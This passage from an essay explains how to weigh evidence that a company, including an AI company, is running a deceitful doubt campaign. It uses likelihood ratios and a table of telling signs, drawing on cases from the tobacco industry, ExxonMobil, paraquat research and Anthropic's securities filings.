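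Snowdon is right that a company's use of five tactics out of six proves almost nothing if an honest campaign can score as highly. But the campaigns look similar partly because the headings are so broad. He matches campaigners' work to mobilise supporters with an industry heading that covers alliances, media work and the creation of front groups. ASH's coalition and a front group both fit under that heading, although only the front group conceals who is behind it. A more detailed list would put them under separate headings.

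Snowdon accepts that the cigarette makers' long denial of the evidence was distinctive enough to call a playbook. He objects to people who apply the term to ordinary lobbying, or use it to avoid arguing about the science. He notes that an accusation of a cover-up assumes there is something to cover up. Critics of an AI company therefore need evidence that its product causes the harm, whatever tactics the company uses.

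### How much a sign should change your mind

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears in deceitful campaigns than in honest ones. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. This ratio matters more than how common the sign is.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 corporate campaigns are deceitful, and that 80% of the deceitful campaigns and 60% of the honest ones pay for research. Then 660 campaigns pay for research, of which 240 are deceitful and 420 are honest. Learning that a company pays for research therefore raises the probability that its campaign is deceitful by only six percentage points, from 30% to about 36%.

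Now suppose that 150 of the 300 deceitful campaigns (half), but only 35 of the 700 honest ones (5%), conceal who paid for the research. About 81% of the campaigns with hidden funding are then deceitful. Hidden funding is rarer than funding in general, even among deceitful campaigns, but it is far better evidence of deceit because honest campaigns seldom need to hide who pays them.

Many weak signs are a poor substitute for one strong sign. Five independent signs, each as weak as paying for research, would raise the probability of a doubt campaign from 30% to about 64%. But the signs usually aren't independent. A company that can afford lobbyists can also afford research grants, trade association fees and advertisements, so counting them separately mostly measures the company's wealth.

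The probability given by the strong sign also depends on how many honest campaigns are assumed to hide their funding. If 15% did so instead of 5%, the probability of deceit would be 59%, not 81%. None of the studies described here measured that rate for AI companies, and doing so would require the comparison group that Snowdon wants. A campaign without a strong sign may still be deceitful. In the illustration, the chance is 18%, because half of the deceitful campaigns don't hide their funding.

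### Signs that discriminate well

The best signs are actions that make sense for a company with something to hide but would be disadvantageous or pointless for one without. Any of them can have an innocent explanation, so the details matter.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Details that make it stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Halted study | The method failed | The company stopped after an unwelcome result and did not try a better method |
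| Refused data access | Privacy or trade secrets | The company refuses even confidential access, or admits only friendly researchers |
| Gagging clause | Protection of trade secrets | The clause covers evidence of harm, or forbids people to mention the clause itself |
| Hidden funding | An oversight | The omissions recur, and the work always helps the funder |
| Securities filing that contradicts lobbying | Lawyers list even remote risks | The company reports a specific danger to investors while denying it to legislators |

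Meta's Facebook study, Project Mercury, would be a strong example of a halted study if the plaintiffs' account is accurate. Outsiders rarely hear of such studies unless an employee talks or the company announced the work beforehand. If companies publicly registered planned studies, as is routine for drug trials, outsiders could notice missing results without a lawsuit.

A refusal to share data is much more common, but it is weak evidence on its own because honest companies have good reasons to keep users' conversations private. The refusal becomes more informative when someone offers a way to address the stated objection, as Liam Byrne did when he asked Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's report. A company that fears leaks to competitors can suggest tighter conditions, so competition becomes a less convincing explanation if it rejects every condition.

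Contracts raise a similar problem. A company can legitimately stop a departing engineer from revealing source code, but a clause that stops a researcher from describing injuries to users mainly protects the company from embarrassment or liability. METR's agreement with Anthropic was less restrictive than a gagging clause because it let METR tell readers that something was missing.

An industry can also maintain secrecy through informal instructions, which a search for gagging clauses would miss. Akselrad and Proctor describe the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a series of 16 conferences at which the Tobacco Institute trained the industry's spokespeople and allies between 1975 and 1988. Its "dean", Walker Merryman, told one class, "when you leave here, let it stay here".

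Hidden funding is the sign outsiders have the best chance of finding. In a 1989 document quoted in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Philip Morris said it would at times "need to speak as independent scientists". Journals' disclosure rules, grant records and court files can expose such arrangements. For example, Swarup's criticism of the ExxonMobil study relied on a negative review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, which he said was conducted at the company's request. Supran and Oreskes pointed out that ExxonMobil had hired her to write it, and cited a copy of the review filed in a Texas court case.

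The payment does not make Neuendorf's criticisms wrong. Supran and Oreskes also had funding, including from the Rockefeller Family Fund, but they disclosed theirs, so readers could take it into account.

Public records don't always reveal a researcher's industry ties. In 2010 the British pathologist Sir Colin Berry published a paper that questioned the link between the weedkiller paraquat and Parkinson's disease. According to Akselrad and Proctor, he did not disclose his work for Syngenta, which makes paraquat. They found the connection in a confidential 2009 company presentation, which described a review by "independent" scientists under his guidance and said that a publication would follow.

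Researchers can compare what a company tells investors in its securities filings with what it tells everyone else. Supran and Oreskes found 24 ExxonMobil documents that discussed the risk of "stranded assets", such as oil reserves that lose their value because of climate policy, but no newspaper advertisements that mentioned it. Their study left out shareholder reports, but the contrast suggests what a search of financial filings might find. A company selling shares in the United States has a strong reason to be candid in its filings, because investors can sue over misleading ones. Its lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of, so a general warning that AI might cause harm means little.

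Anthropic was more specific in an amended filing for its 2026 share offering. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. This is compatible with its August risk report, which sounded less serious, because the report described the speed-up so far and the filing relied partly on expectations. METR had published its estimate of the acceleration five days before the filing, so investors were not the only people to learn of it.

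This statement is also consistent with Anthropic's lobbying. The draft bill that the company showed to congressional offices in October had provisions on AI that automates AI research, so it treated the same danger as real in both the statement and the bill. The two would conflict if Anthropic told investors that the danger was close and told Congress that it was remote.
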